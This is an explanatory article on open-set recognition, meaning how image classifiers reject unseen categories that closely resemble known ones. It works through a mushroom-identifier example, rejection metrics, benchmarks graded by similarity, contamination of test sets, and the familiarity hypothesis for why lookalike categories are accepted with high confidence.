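# Rejecting unseen categories that look like the known ones: open-set recognition under fine-grained semantic shift

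## What it means for a classifier to reject an unseen category

A mushroom identifier is an image classifier, software that assigns a photograph one name from a fixed list of species. Suppose a developer trains one on labelled photographs of three edible mushrooms: the field mushroom, the horse mushroom and the chanterelle. A user then photographs a yellow stainer, a poisonous relative of the field mushroom that looks much like it. The yellow stainer is not on the list, so any name the classifier returns will be wrong, and it will most likely return "field mushroom". The safe response would be to name no species, but an ordinary classifier cannot do that.

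*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives three motivating cases: mistaking a dangerous new mushroom for a familiar safe one, monitoring species, and screening for counterfeit goods. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a diagnostic tool that covers five skin conditions labels a sixth as one of the five.

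### The task and its neighbours

The three edible species are the known classes, which are the categories with labelled images in the training set. The yellow stainer is an unknown class, which the classifier encounters in use but never saw in training. Its photographs are called lookalikes, or "near-known unknowns" in some papers, because it closely resembles a known class. The setting is fine-grained because the categories differ in small details, as species of one genus do.

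In closed-set classification, the setting in which developers usually train models and report accuracy, every test image belongs to a known class. In open-set recognition, a test image may also belong to an unknown class. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, call the set of known classes C and the set of unknown classes U. The model must still return a probability for each class in C, but it must also return a score for whether the image belongs to any class in C. Nobody can list every class in U, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, treat as infinite, so no training set can cover it.

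Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ from the training data in any way. Lang and colleagues treat open-set recognition as a special case because it flags only inputs from new categories. Open-set recognition also requires the system to classify images from known categories correctly. The two fields have different training conventions as well. Vaze and colleagues note that work on out-of-distribution detection may use example outliers during training, which makes results hard to compare across the fields.

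Open-set recognition deals with semantic shift, a change in which categories appear. Covariate shift is a change in the images while the categories stay the same, as when field mushrooms are photographed at dusk or with a cheaper phone. Bahavan and colleagues define both using probabilities. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation of label to input p(y|x) does not. Under semantic shift, new classes change p(y|x), while p(x) ideally stays about the same. In practice, p(x) also changes because a new species always brings some new pixels, but it changes less when the new species is closer to a known one.

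The distinction between a new category and a change in appearance determines what counts as a mistake. A detector of distribution shift is right to flag a dusk photograph of a field mushroom if it differs from the training data, but an open-set recogniser that rejects the same photograph makes an error, because the category is known. In use, both shifts can occur together, but Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) observe in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that guarantees for open-set recognition mostly assume a fixed distribution of known classes. Their own method has guarantees when that distribution changes, provided the new class is separable from the known ones, a condition that lookalikes may not meet.

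### From a photograph to a decision

A typical classifier works in two stages. The first is an encoder, a deep neural network that turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a network used often in this literature, produces 2,048 of them. Training adjusts the encoder until the features are enough to tell the known classes apart.

The second stage is a linear layer. For each known class, it computes a weighted sum of the features, called the class's logit. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means more support for the class.

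The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If l_c is the logit of class c,

p_c = exp(l_c) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

where the sum runs over all known classes. Every p_c is positive and together they add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 7, 4 and 3.5 give the first class a probability of 0.93, and so do logits of 2, −1 and −1.5, although the support for every class is five units lower in the second case. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, put it this way: softmax confidence is a relative score, which measures the best match among the available labels and leaves open whether any of them is a good match. Dhamija and colleagues recount an early repair by Matan and colleagues, who added a constant to the denominator so that all the probabilities drop when all the logits are small.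 The constant acts as a class for "none of the above". Standard softmax has no such term.

To get a rejection out of this machinery, the developer adds a score S(x), higher for images that look more known, and a threshold θ:

- if S(x) ≥ θ, accept the image and return the known class with the highest probability;
- if S(x) < θ, return "unknown".

The score does not affect which species the classifier predicts. The classifier can accept an image of a known species and still name the wrong one, which matters for the metrics below.

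The two simplest scores use the classifier's outputs and need no further training. The maximum softmax probability, S(x) = max_c p_c, is the standard baseline and is also called the classifier's confidence. The maximum logit score, which Vaze and colleagues proposed for this task, is the highest logit before softmax, S(x) = max_c l_c. In the example above, the first score is 0.93 for both images, while the second is 7 for one and 2 for the other. The maximum logit therefore keeps some information that softmax removes, though that alone does not make it the better score for lookalikes.

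A threshold cannot separate known from unknown images if their scores overlap. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and fed it characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. The network gave most of those characters a high softmax probability for some digit, so a threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the digits. Every metric in this field measures some aspect of this trade-off between rejecting unknown images and accepting known ones.

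### Measuring rejection on ten photographs

The table lists an invented test set for the mushroom identifier, sorted by each photograph's highest logit. Six photographs show known species and four (C, F, H and J) show unknown ones.

| Photo | True species | Classifier's label | Highest probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | field mushroom | field mushroom | 0.99 | 12 |
| B | horse mushroom | horse mushroom | 0.98 | 11 |
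| C | yellow stainer (unknown) | field mushroom | 0.97 | 10 |
| D | chanterelle | chanterelle | 0.95 | 9 |
| E | field mushroom | field mushroom | 0.96 | 8 |
| F | yellow stainer (unknown) | field mushroom | 0.93 | 7 |
| G | horse mushroom | field mushroom | 0.55 | 6 |
| H | fly agaric (unknown) | chanterelle | 0.60 | 5 |
| I | chanterelle | chanterelle | 0.85 | 4 |
| J | bracket fungus (unknown) | chanterelle | 0.93 | 2 |

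Closed-set accuracy covers only the six photographs of known categories. The classifier labels five correctly and G incorrectly, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. For now, the score is the maximum logit.

If the developer sets the threshold at 6, the system accepts photographs A to G. The known rejection rate is the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects. Here it rejects one of the six, photograph I, so the rate is 17%. It accepts two of the four unknown photographs, C and F, so the false acceptance rate is 50%. Papers usually call this the false positive rate, where "positive" means "accepted as known".

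Chen and colleagues introduced high-confidence false acceptance, which is measured only on unknown images whose highest class probability is at least 0.9. It is the fraction of those images that the system accepts. C, F and J meet the threshold, and the system accepts C and F, so the figure is 2/3, or 67%. They want this number because a pipeline may send doubtful cases to a person and act on confident ones without review.

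The share of confident unknowns that a system accepts is undefined if no unknown image reaches a maximum softmax probability of 0.9. It is 100% by construction if the system uses that probability as its score and sets the acceptance threshold at 0.9 or lower. A system can also reduce this share by rejecting nearly everything, so it has to be reported with the rejection rate for known images. On a benchmark of aircraft variants, one method in Chen and colleagues' comparison accepted only 3% of the confident unknowns but rejected 84% of the known images.

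These figures each hold for a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. It equals the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Six known and four unknown photographs make 24 pairs. A and B each score higher than all four unknowns, D and E higher than three, G higher than two and I higher than one. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

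FPR95 is the share of unknown images the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. With only six known photographs, 95% means all six, so the threshold has to drop to 4. The system then also accepts C, F and H, which makes FPR95 75%. Some researchers treat the unknown images as the positives instead, which changes FPR95 but not AUROC. FPR95 is then the share of known images rejected when the system catches 95% of the unknown ones, which is 67% on this set.

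Neither metric takes into account whether accepted images are labeled correctly. AUROC gives full credit for ranking G above H and J, although accepting G means telling the user that a horse mushroom is a field mushroom. Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) to include label correctness. At each threshold, it pairs the false positive rate with the correct classification rate, which is the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. At a threshold of 6, the correct classification rate is 4/6, since A, B, D and E are accepted with the right label and G with the wrong one, and the false positive rate is 2/4. Varying the threshold traces a curve. Here the correct classification rate is 33% when no unknowns are accepted, 67% when one or two are, and 83% when three or more are.

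Authors often report the area under this curve, which they also call OSCR. *OpenAUC* (2022) proves, for a slightly generalised version of the curve, that this area is also a count over pairs. A pair counts only if the classifier labels the known image correctly and ranks it above the unknown one. G's two pairs therefore don't count, which leaves 15 of 24, or 62.5%.

*OpenAUC* argues that reporting accuracy and AUROC side by side is not enough, and the toy set supports this. If the one mislabelled photograph is A instead of G, accuracy is still 83% and AUROC is still 71%, but OSCR falls to 13/24, or 54%, because the classifier now mislabels the photograph it accepts most confidently.

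AUROC can also change while OSCR stays the same. With the original labels, scoring the photographs by maximum softmax probability instead of maximum logit lowers AUROC from 71% to 62.5% but leaves OSCR unchanged. The whole drop comes from G, a photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which now ranks below every unknown photograph.

*GHOST* (2025) objects to summarizing an OSCR curve by the area under it because the area, like AUROC, averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system uses only one. It instead uses the false positive rate at the point where the correct classification rate is still 95% of closed-set accuracy. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends plotting the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis, since most applications can tolerate only very few false positives. It also reports that some methods give so many images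 a score of 1, to any reasonable precision, that no threshold yields a low false positive rate and the curve ends before reaching that range.

Chen and colleagues' results on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, half of them treated as known, show how far the metrics can diverge on real data. They trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a pretrained encoder, and scored images by maximum softmax probability. AUROC was 85%, which sounds respectable, but FPR95 was 82%. At the operating point they used, the system rejected 24% of the known birds and accepted 16% of the unknown ones, but among unknown birds with a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44%.

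### Why likeness is a special difficulty

In much of machine learning, a new category is easier to handle when it resembles the known ones. Transfer learning, which reuses an encoder trained on one set of categories for another set, works better when the two sets are alike because the features already capture the relevant details. Similarity also helps zero-shot classification, in which a model names categories it had no training images for. Lang and colleagues point out that similarity has the opposite effect in open-set recognition, where Vaze and colleagues had already found that a smaller semantic shift makes rejection harder. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for confusing a new category with a similar known one at high confidence. A developer who wants to add the yellow stainer to the mushroom identifier can start from an encoder that already handles field mushrooms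 and will probably need few new photographs. Until the yellow stainer is added, the same features make it easy for the identifier to accept it as a field mushroom.

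## Building a test in which the unknown categories resemble the known ones

Until about 2021, researchers mostly tested open-set recognition by dividing the classes of ordinary classification datasets into known and unknown. Vaze and colleagues describe the usual splits. With CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as ships, trucks and frogs, researchers picked six classes at random as known and used the other four as unknown. With TinyImageNet, a 200-class sample of the large ImageNet photo collection, they trained on 20 classes and held back 180. In a variant called CIFAR+N, four CIFAR-10 classes, for example airplane, automobile, ship and truck, were known, and the unknown classes came from CIFAR-100, a separate dataset that includes bees, porcupines and babies.

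A well-trained classifier using the maximum logit score did well on these tests, reaching an AUROC of 93.6% on CIFAR-10, 97.9% on CIFAR+N with ten unknown classes, and 83.0% on TinyImageNet. But many features distinguish a porcupine from a truck, and none of them would help a truck classifier reject an unfamiliar make of truck.

### How the older tests hide lookalikes

A random split may put a few lookalikes among the unknown classes, but their share is left to chance, and they have little effect on the final score. The AUROC on a mixed test set is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by the number of unknown images in each, because AUROC is computed over pairs of known and unknown images. Suppose 10% of the unknown images are lookalikes with an AUROC of 65%, and the rest have an AUROC of 95%. The overall AUROC is then 92%. A new method that raised the AUROC on lookalikes to 75%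 would raise the overall AUROC by only one point.

Tests with few classes also leave the definition of a class unclear. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier that is trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats and then shown a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds but known if they are dogs and cats, and the two training classes don't show which is intended. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has far better evidence that the classes are species, which is why Vaze and colleagues turned to fine-grained datasets.

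A method can also score well partly by detecting how the pictures were made when a test takes its unknown images from a different dataset, as CIFAR+N does. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared images of new categories with images of known categories in unfamiliar styles, with both groups at matching distances from the training images. Several recent detectors flagged the unfamiliar styles more readily than the new categories.

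### Grading by attributes and names

The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built to replace these tests, chooses unknown classes by how closely they resemble known ones. Its bird part uses CUB, whose makers labelled every photograph for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species, the benchmark takes the frequency of each attribute across its photographs. That gives a vector of 312 numbers between 0 and 1, which Vaze and colleagues scale to length one and call m. The similarity of two species is the dot product of their vectors, and the grade of an unknown species u depends on its closest match among the known species C:

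similarity(u) = max over k in C of m_u · m_k

They treated 100 species as known, ranked the other 100 by this number, and divided the ranking into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard species. To make the CUB test harder than a typical random split of the same birds, they drew a million random sets of 100 known species and kept the one that gave the hardest unknowns.

The other datasets have no such attribute table, so the benchmark grades difficulty by their labels. FGVC-Aircraft has a three-level tree of manufacturer, family and variant. An unknown variant is hard if a known variant belongs to the same family (an A330-200 and an A330-300, for example), medium if only the manufacturer matches, and easy if neither matches. Stanford Cars is graded by class name, so two cars that differ only in model year form a hard pair, and two models by the same maker form an easy one.

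For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues measured the distance between two classes as the length of the path between them in WordNet, the tree of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels. They used the standard 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K) as the known set and drew unknown classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. They ranked the unknown classes by their total distance to all 1,000 known classes, then picked an easy and a hard set of 1,000 classes each.

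That sum is a weaker measure of likeness than the maximum they used for birds. A viola looks almost exactly like a violin, which is a known class, but its total also includes the distance to every known dog, bird and vehicle, so its distance to the violin has little effect on the total.

The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit score with a ResNet-50 encoder. The published hard split combines the medium and hard grades where both exist.

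| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes (easy / hard) | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 100 | 32 / 68 | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% |

The classifier is the same in both columns, so the drop of six to nine points comes from the choice of unknown classes. Earlier work had measured difficulty by "openness", which depends only on how many classes are known and how many are unknown. To compare the effect of openness with that of class choice, Vaze and colleagues drew 1,000 and then 10,000 unknown ImageNet classes at random. The tenfold increase lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. This is roughly what one would expect, since AUROC is an average over pairs and should barely change when more classes come from the same pool. A developer who wants a harder test therefore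 has to choose unknown classes closer to the known ones rather than add more.

### Grading by position in the tree of life

Two or three grades give only a rough idea of how rejection depends on similarity. Lang and colleagues used biological taxonomy as a finer scale. Their benchmark, iNat2021-OSR, draws on iNat2021, a collection of over 2.5 million photographs of 10,000 species from the nature-observation site iNaturalist. The taxonomy is a tree that runs from species up through genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The hop distance of an unknown species is the number of steps up this tree to the nearest ancestor it shares with any known species. For example, an unknown bird from a known genus is one hop away, while an oak is seven hops from any bird.

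The benchmark has two versions. One trains on 210,323 photographs of 745 bird species, the other on 398,952 photographs of 1,501 insect species. The unknown species fall into seven groups:

| Hops | Nearest shared ancestor | Unknown species (birds known) | Unknown species (insects known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | class | 94 | 88 |
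| 5 | phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | kingdom | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | none below the top | 4,607 | 4,587 |

Each species contributes ten test photographs. Lang and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so that no encoder had seen the unknown species in pretraining.

At one hop, a single model with the maximum logit score reached an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. Averaging the outputs of five models raised these to 70.1% and 78.0%. For birds, this means that the classifier ranks almost a third of the pairs of one known and one unknown image the wrong way round. AUROC rises with distance up to six hops, with a break between four and five hops, where the unknown species are no longer birds (or insects). Species in the bird training set are at most four hops apart, so a species five or more hops away is further from the known birds than any two species the classifier had to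 learn to tell apart.

The curve dips at seven hops, where plants and fungi are harder for the bird and insect classifiers to reject than animals from another phylum, although they are further away in the tree. Lang and colleagues suggest that this happens because plants appear in the background of many training photographs, so leaves and stems become part of what a known image looks like, but they did not test this. The explanation fits plants better than fungi, and scoring the two separately would be an easy way to check it.

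One hop means "same genus" for both birds and insects, yet their AUROCs are seven points apart. The insect classifier was also better at classifying known categories, with 82.9% accuracy against 67.4%, so the gap may reflect the classifier, the look of the animals or both. A developer can compare hops within one benchmark but should not expect a hop to be equally difficult across groups.

### Unknown species from next door

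Hop distance gives an orderly scale, but people don't encounter unknown species in that order. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) is based instead on the situation of an ecologist who runs an automatic moth trap. Its known classes come from the AMI dataset, which *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) introduced for insect monitoring. These classes are moth species from three regions, with 2,497 in northeastern North America, 2,603 in western Europe, and 636 in Central America.

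Each region has several sets of unknown images, which correspond to different surprises in the field.

- **Local moths** stand in for species that nobody has yet documented in the region. Chen, Lang and colleagues extended each region's borders by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, listed every moth species with a record in the larger area, and removed the known ones. This left 617 species for North America, 458 for Europe and 1,724 for Central America. They allowed less room to the north and south because species change faster in that direction.
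- **Non-local moths** stand in for introduced or invasive species. They are 4,662 species from Australia, which is far from all three regions.
- **Non-moths** are 35,000 photographs of other insects and some arachnids that might wander into the trap.
- **Field images**, for Central America only, are 197 photographs of 133 species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The text of the paper counts 59 of these species as probably new to science, though a table caption says 57. The evidence is DNA: their sequences differ by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database, a common threshold for separating sibling species.

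With the maximum softmax probability as the score, AUROC in North America was 86.7% for local moths, 93.6% for Australian moths and 94.3% for non-moths. The European results were almost the same. Chen, Lang and colleagues attribute the gap to how closely the unknown species are related to the known ones. In North America, 75% of the local unknown species share a genus with a known species, compared with 12% of the Australian ones.

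Central America fits this explanation less well. There, 45% of the local unknowns share a genus with a known species, against 3% of the Australian moths, but the same score reached an AUROC of 86.7% on the local unknowns and 88.0% on the Australian moths. The Central American classifier was trained on far fewer images (72,188, against 870,336 in North America), which may have limited it on both groups. Some methods that train on extra moth images show a gap of around four points between the groups, so lookalikes are still a problem in this region, though not equally for every classifier.

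A classifier might do well on the benchmark by recognising unfamiliar moths from their backgrounds, for example if unknown species tended to sit on different surfaces. To test this, Chen, Lang and colleagues painted over either the moth or the background in 2,292 Central American photographs. AUROC was 80.0% with the original photographs and 76.0% without the background. Without the moth, it fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, so the score evidently depends on the animal.

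The other check used the field images from Barro Colorado. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of known images, the scoring methods that did well on local moths also tended to do well on these images. That supports using neighbouring species as a substitute for undescribed ones, though 197 photographs are not many, and the benchmark contains no low-resolution camera-trap images. *CUBE* (2026), which introduces a method for open-set insect recognition, reports results on the Central American part of the benchmark. Its stated motivation is that local unknowns may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known species.

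### What the distances leave out

All of these grades are substitutes for visual likeness, and each is inaccurate in a different way. A tree of life records descent, which usually but not always matches appearance. The false chanterelle looks much like a chanterelle but belongs to a different order, so for the mushroom identifier it is four hops away, as far as a fungus that resembles nothing on the list. Lang and colleagues point out that sex and age differences within a species can change an animal's looks more than a change of species does.

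WordNet is worse, because it was not designed to describe appearance. Yang and colleagues found that "basin" and "lakeside" lie far apart in the tree although many of their photographs are interchangeable. An Aqualung is breathing equipment and a scuba diver is a person, yet nearly every photograph of an Aqualung shows a scuba diver. Branches also differ in depth, so the same path length may separate two dog breeds in one branch and two quite different objects in another. Lang and colleagues ruled out ImageNet for their study partly for this reason.

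Attribute tables are closer to what a camera records, but they include only what somebody chose to label. The similarity formula for CUB also doesn't give more weight to the attributes that distinguish a given pair, so a single wing bar that separates two species is just one entry among 312. Averaging over a species hides variation within it. If the females of an unknown bird are indistinguishable from those of a known one but the males are not, the pair gets a middling score even though half of the unknown birds look just like known ones. The problem is obvious for grades based on car names, which Vaze and colleagues call the most troublesome to define.

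Another option is to measure likeness from the images themselves. Yang and colleagues ran their test images through an encoder trained without labels on a separate photo collection, then measured each image's distance to the nearest training image. As expected, AUROC rose with this distance. The method works image by image and needs no tree, but it misses whatever the encoder overlooks. An encoder that ignores the ring on a mushroom's stem, for example, will place some species too close together and others too far apart.

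Averages over a grade can also hide differences between categories. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on 64 unknown classes one at a time, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. The best detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, often as barn spiders. It also accepted 84% of donuts, confusing them with bagels, which few people would do. A classifier trained with "fur seal" as a class identified 92% of the fur seals correctly and called only 6% of them sea lions. The photographs therefore contained enough detail to tell the two apart, but the first classifier's training had not required it to use that detail.

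### Unknown images that show known classes

Moving the unknown classes closer to the known ones creates a risk that some "unknown" images actually belong to known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random photographs from each of a dozen test sets for ImageNet classifiers, looking for anything that belonged to one of the 1,000 known classes. They found known-class objects in 41.6% of the images sampled from the hard ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 53.4% of those from the easy split. Two other popular sets, Places and Species, were also above 50%. The lowest rate was 2.5%, in a selection of iNaturalist plants.

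Some of this contamination is in the labels. The benchmark treats "rainbow lorikeet" as unknown, although "lorikeet" is a known class. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in the Species dataset, which includes the yellow stainer as an unknown category even though the ImageNet-1K class "agaric" covers it. Other contamination is in the scene. A photograph labelled "table knife" often contains a plate, and "plate" is a known class.

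When images in the unknown set also contain known classes, the test penalises good classifiers. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong model recognises the oranges and accepts the image, which the test counts as an error. A weaker model classifies the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the system rejects the image and is marked correct. Cleaning the test sets lowered the measured false acceptance rates, in some cases by more than half. The rates fell more for one method than for another, so contamination also distorts comparisons between methods.

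If the contaminated photographs in the easy ImageNet split scored just like ordinary known ones, each would contribute an AUROC of 50% on average, and a perfect detector could reach no more than 73% on that split. The figure in the table above is 78.7%, so these photographs must score somewhat lower than ordinary known images, perhaps because the known object is often small or off to one side. Nobody can therefore correct the published numbers with a formula. Since contamination probably lowers AUROC and the easy split has more of it, a cleaned test would likely show a wider gap between easy and hard than the reported six points. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not audit the CUB and aircraft splits, but the concern does not carry over to them because a typical photograph there shows one bird or one aeroplane.

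Repairing a test set takes manual work. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that automatic filtering cannot produce a clean and difficult set, because the filter would already have to solve the problem the set is meant to pose. For NINCO, their own set, they checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and taxonomies, then looked at every image alongside the five known classes that a classifier ranked most likely. They removed anything doubtful and kept 5,879 images. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes for their set, ImageNet-OOD, and another 6 hours on a final review. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still includes both sets in its test data.

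But an audit that discards every case in which a person hesitates will also discard many of the lookalikes that a fine-grained test is meant to include. Yang and colleagues removed every class under "organism" in WordNet, because its biological categories overlap in confusing ways, and pairs such as violin and viola, because human labellers mix them up. The remaining data is very clean but contains no unseen species from a known genus. Better labels can prevent this. An expert, or a DNA sequence as on Barro Colorado, can establish that a photograph shows an unknown species even when a casual viewer could not.

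### Building a split for one's own data

A developer with a labelled collection and a rough idea of where the classifier will run can put these lessons together as follows.

1. **Write down what makes two images the same class.** For the mushroom identifier, a young field mushroom and an old one are the same class, and a yellow stainer is a different one. Check each label for broader meanings, since "agaric" as a class name would make the yellow stainer known.

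2. **List the unknown classes that users will actually meet.** The border rule from Open-Insect works for anything with a map: take what occurs just outside the area that the known classes cover. For mushrooms, add the species that field guides warn about as confusions, whatever their place in the tree.

3. **Grade each unknown class by its nearest known class.** Use the label tree or an attribute table, and then a second measure, such as distance under an encoder that is not part of the system under test. Look at the pairs on which the two disagree; the false chanterelle would turn up here. Do not grade by the mistakes of one classifier. The makers of ImageNet-O, another test set, picked images on which a particular ResNet-50 was confident, and a set built that way is hardest for the model that chose it.

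4. **Take known and unknown images from the same source.** If hobbyists photographed the known mushrooms with phones and a museum photographed the unknown ones, a high AUROC may only show that the system can recognise a museum.

5. **Keep separate unknown classes for tuning.** The classes used to choose settings should not return in the test. Chen, Lang and colleagues went further with their extra training images and left out any genus that occurs among the test unknowns but not among the known species, because a model could learn to reject the whole genus.

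6. **Inspect the unknown images for known classes.** Show the classifier's top five guesses beside each photograph to jog the inspector's memory. If there are too many to check, inspect a random sample and report the contamination rate. Checking only the images that one classifier accepts will flatter that classifier. Send difficult lookalikes to an expert and keep them if the label holds.

7. **Report results by grade and by class.** Give the number of classes as well as images, because photographs of one species tend to succeed or fail together. The hardest grade of the aircraft test has 433 images but only 13 variants, and two or three unusual ones could shift its score. If a single figure is necessary, weight the grades by how often users are likely to meet them.

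8. **Collect a small set from real use.** A couple of hundred photographs with reliable labels will not support fine comparisons between methods. They can show whether a method that does well on the constructed split also does well on the unknown species that people bring to it.

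## Why classifiers accept lookalikes with confidence

On the graded tests, classifiers rejected distant categories fairly well but still mistook fur seals for sea lions. This is partly because softmax compares the known classes only with one another, but that explains errors on distant unknowns better than errors on lookalikes. Classifiers accept lookalikes mainly because lookalikes have the features that the encoder learned for a known class, and because the encoder may have no feature for what makes them different.

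### Softmax compares the known classes with one another

Suppose the mushroom identifier gives three photographs these logits for field mushroom, horse mushroom and chanterelle, in that order.

| Photograph | Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom (known) | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 |
| Puffball (distant unknown) | 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Yellow stainer (lookalike) | 7.2, 1.5, 1 | 0.995 | 7.2 |

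The puffball's highest logit is only half the field mushroom's, but its probability is still 0.93. A threshold of 6 on the highest logit would reject the puffball and accept the field mushroom.

The same threshold accepts the yellow stainer, which has a high logit and a wide lead over the other classes. A threshold of 7.5 would separate these two photographs, but the logits of real field mushrooms vary by far more than 0.8. In the ten-photograph test set, the logits of known images ranged from 4 to 12.

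Matan and colleagues proposed an early fix, adding a constant to the softmax denominator, but it has the same weakness. A constant of e³ acts like a fourth class whose logit is always 3. It lowers the puffball's probability to 0.69 but the yellow stainer's only to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the field mushroom.

The training loss adds to the problem. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct label. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, note that adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine how high the logit of a good match should be. In their networks, small starting weights and a penalty on large weights kept the weights centred on zero, which gave the logits a stable level. How useful the highest logit is therefore depends partly on training choices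 unrelated to unknown classes.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a threshold on softmax improves open-set recognition somewhat but does not satisfy the formal definition of the task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute the shortfall to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Label uncertainty is doubt about which known class an image belongs to, but a rejection rule needs to measure doubt about whether the image belongs to any known class.

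Classifiers can be unsure about images from known classes and confident about images from unknown ones. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several valid labels. The classifiers were unsure about these images, although all of them belonged to known classes, and scores based on logits separated them from the unknown images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about striped textures, an unknown class, as about known images, and the AUROC was close to 50%. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of such scores was above 60%.

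Some developers try to measure a different uncertainty, which concerns the network's parameters and comes from limited training data. They estimate it by comparing several networks or by Bayesian methods, which work with a probability distribution over parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set gains images of known classes, while the number of unknown classes stays the same. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian linear layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed features. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting unknown images and approached the performance of an ordinary classifier.

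### Unknown images lack familiar features

To see why the puffball's logit is low and the yellow stainer's is high, it helps to look at how the linear layer computes them. Leaving aside any constant term, the logit of class k is

l_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j

where z_j is the strength of feature j in the image and w_kj is the weight that class k gives it. Suppose four features make up the field mushroom's logit: a rounded white cap with weight 4, a ring on the stem with weight 1.5, pink-to-brown gills with weight 1.5 and a short pale stem with weight 1. A field mushroom that shows all four at full strength scores 8. A puffball is round and white but has no ring, gills or stem, so it scores 4.

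A yellow stainer has all four features. Its young cap is a little boxier, so the cap feature might reach only 0.8, for a total of 3.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.2. A mushroom picker would take the bright yellow stain on its cut flesh as a warning, but the stain doesn't affect the logit unless some feature responds to it.

Dietterich and Guyer call this account the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that logit-based rejection works mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and hardly at all by detecting new ones.

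Some of their evidence comes from the norm of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Vaze and colleagues had trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and found much smaller norms for images of the other four. Dietterich and Guyer counted features on a similar split and found that about ten exceeded a strength of 1 in the average known image, compared with six in the average unknown one. Weaker features produce smaller logits. The puffball's logits in the table above are exactly half the field mushroom's, as they would be if every feature were half as strong.

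A small norm could also come from an unusual background, so Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belonged to the object. They used PASCAL VOC, a photo collection with hand-drawn object outlines. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, and treated seven others, including cats, cars and buses, as unknown. For each photograph of a known class, they heavily blurred the object in a copy and left the background intact. A feature that weakened under the blur responded to the presence of something on the object, while one that grew stronger responded to an absence.

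They then compared the logits of each unknown image with the average for known images that received the same label. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, weak presence features with positive weights lowered the logit by 6.2. Absence features with negative weights lowered it by another 1.1, and everything else on the object by less than 0.2. Across all 857 unknown images, the presence features with positive weights explained nearly all the variation in the score.

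The unknown images with the highest scores matter most for lookalikes. In these images, the same presence features were stronger than in the average known image, so they raised the logit. These images were in the familiarity trap. By the only evidence the classifier used, they were better examples of the known class than many of its real members. Lang and colleagues suspect that features shared by related classes are a major cause of the trap, since an unknown class related to a known one is likely to have them too.

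The hypothesis also predicts errors on known images. If a low score means that familiar features are missing, hiding part of a known object should make it look unknown. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs. AUROC was 67% when the known and unknown images were both sharp, and 54% when they blurred the known objects. A field mushroom half hidden by grass may therefore score lower than a yellow stainer in full view.

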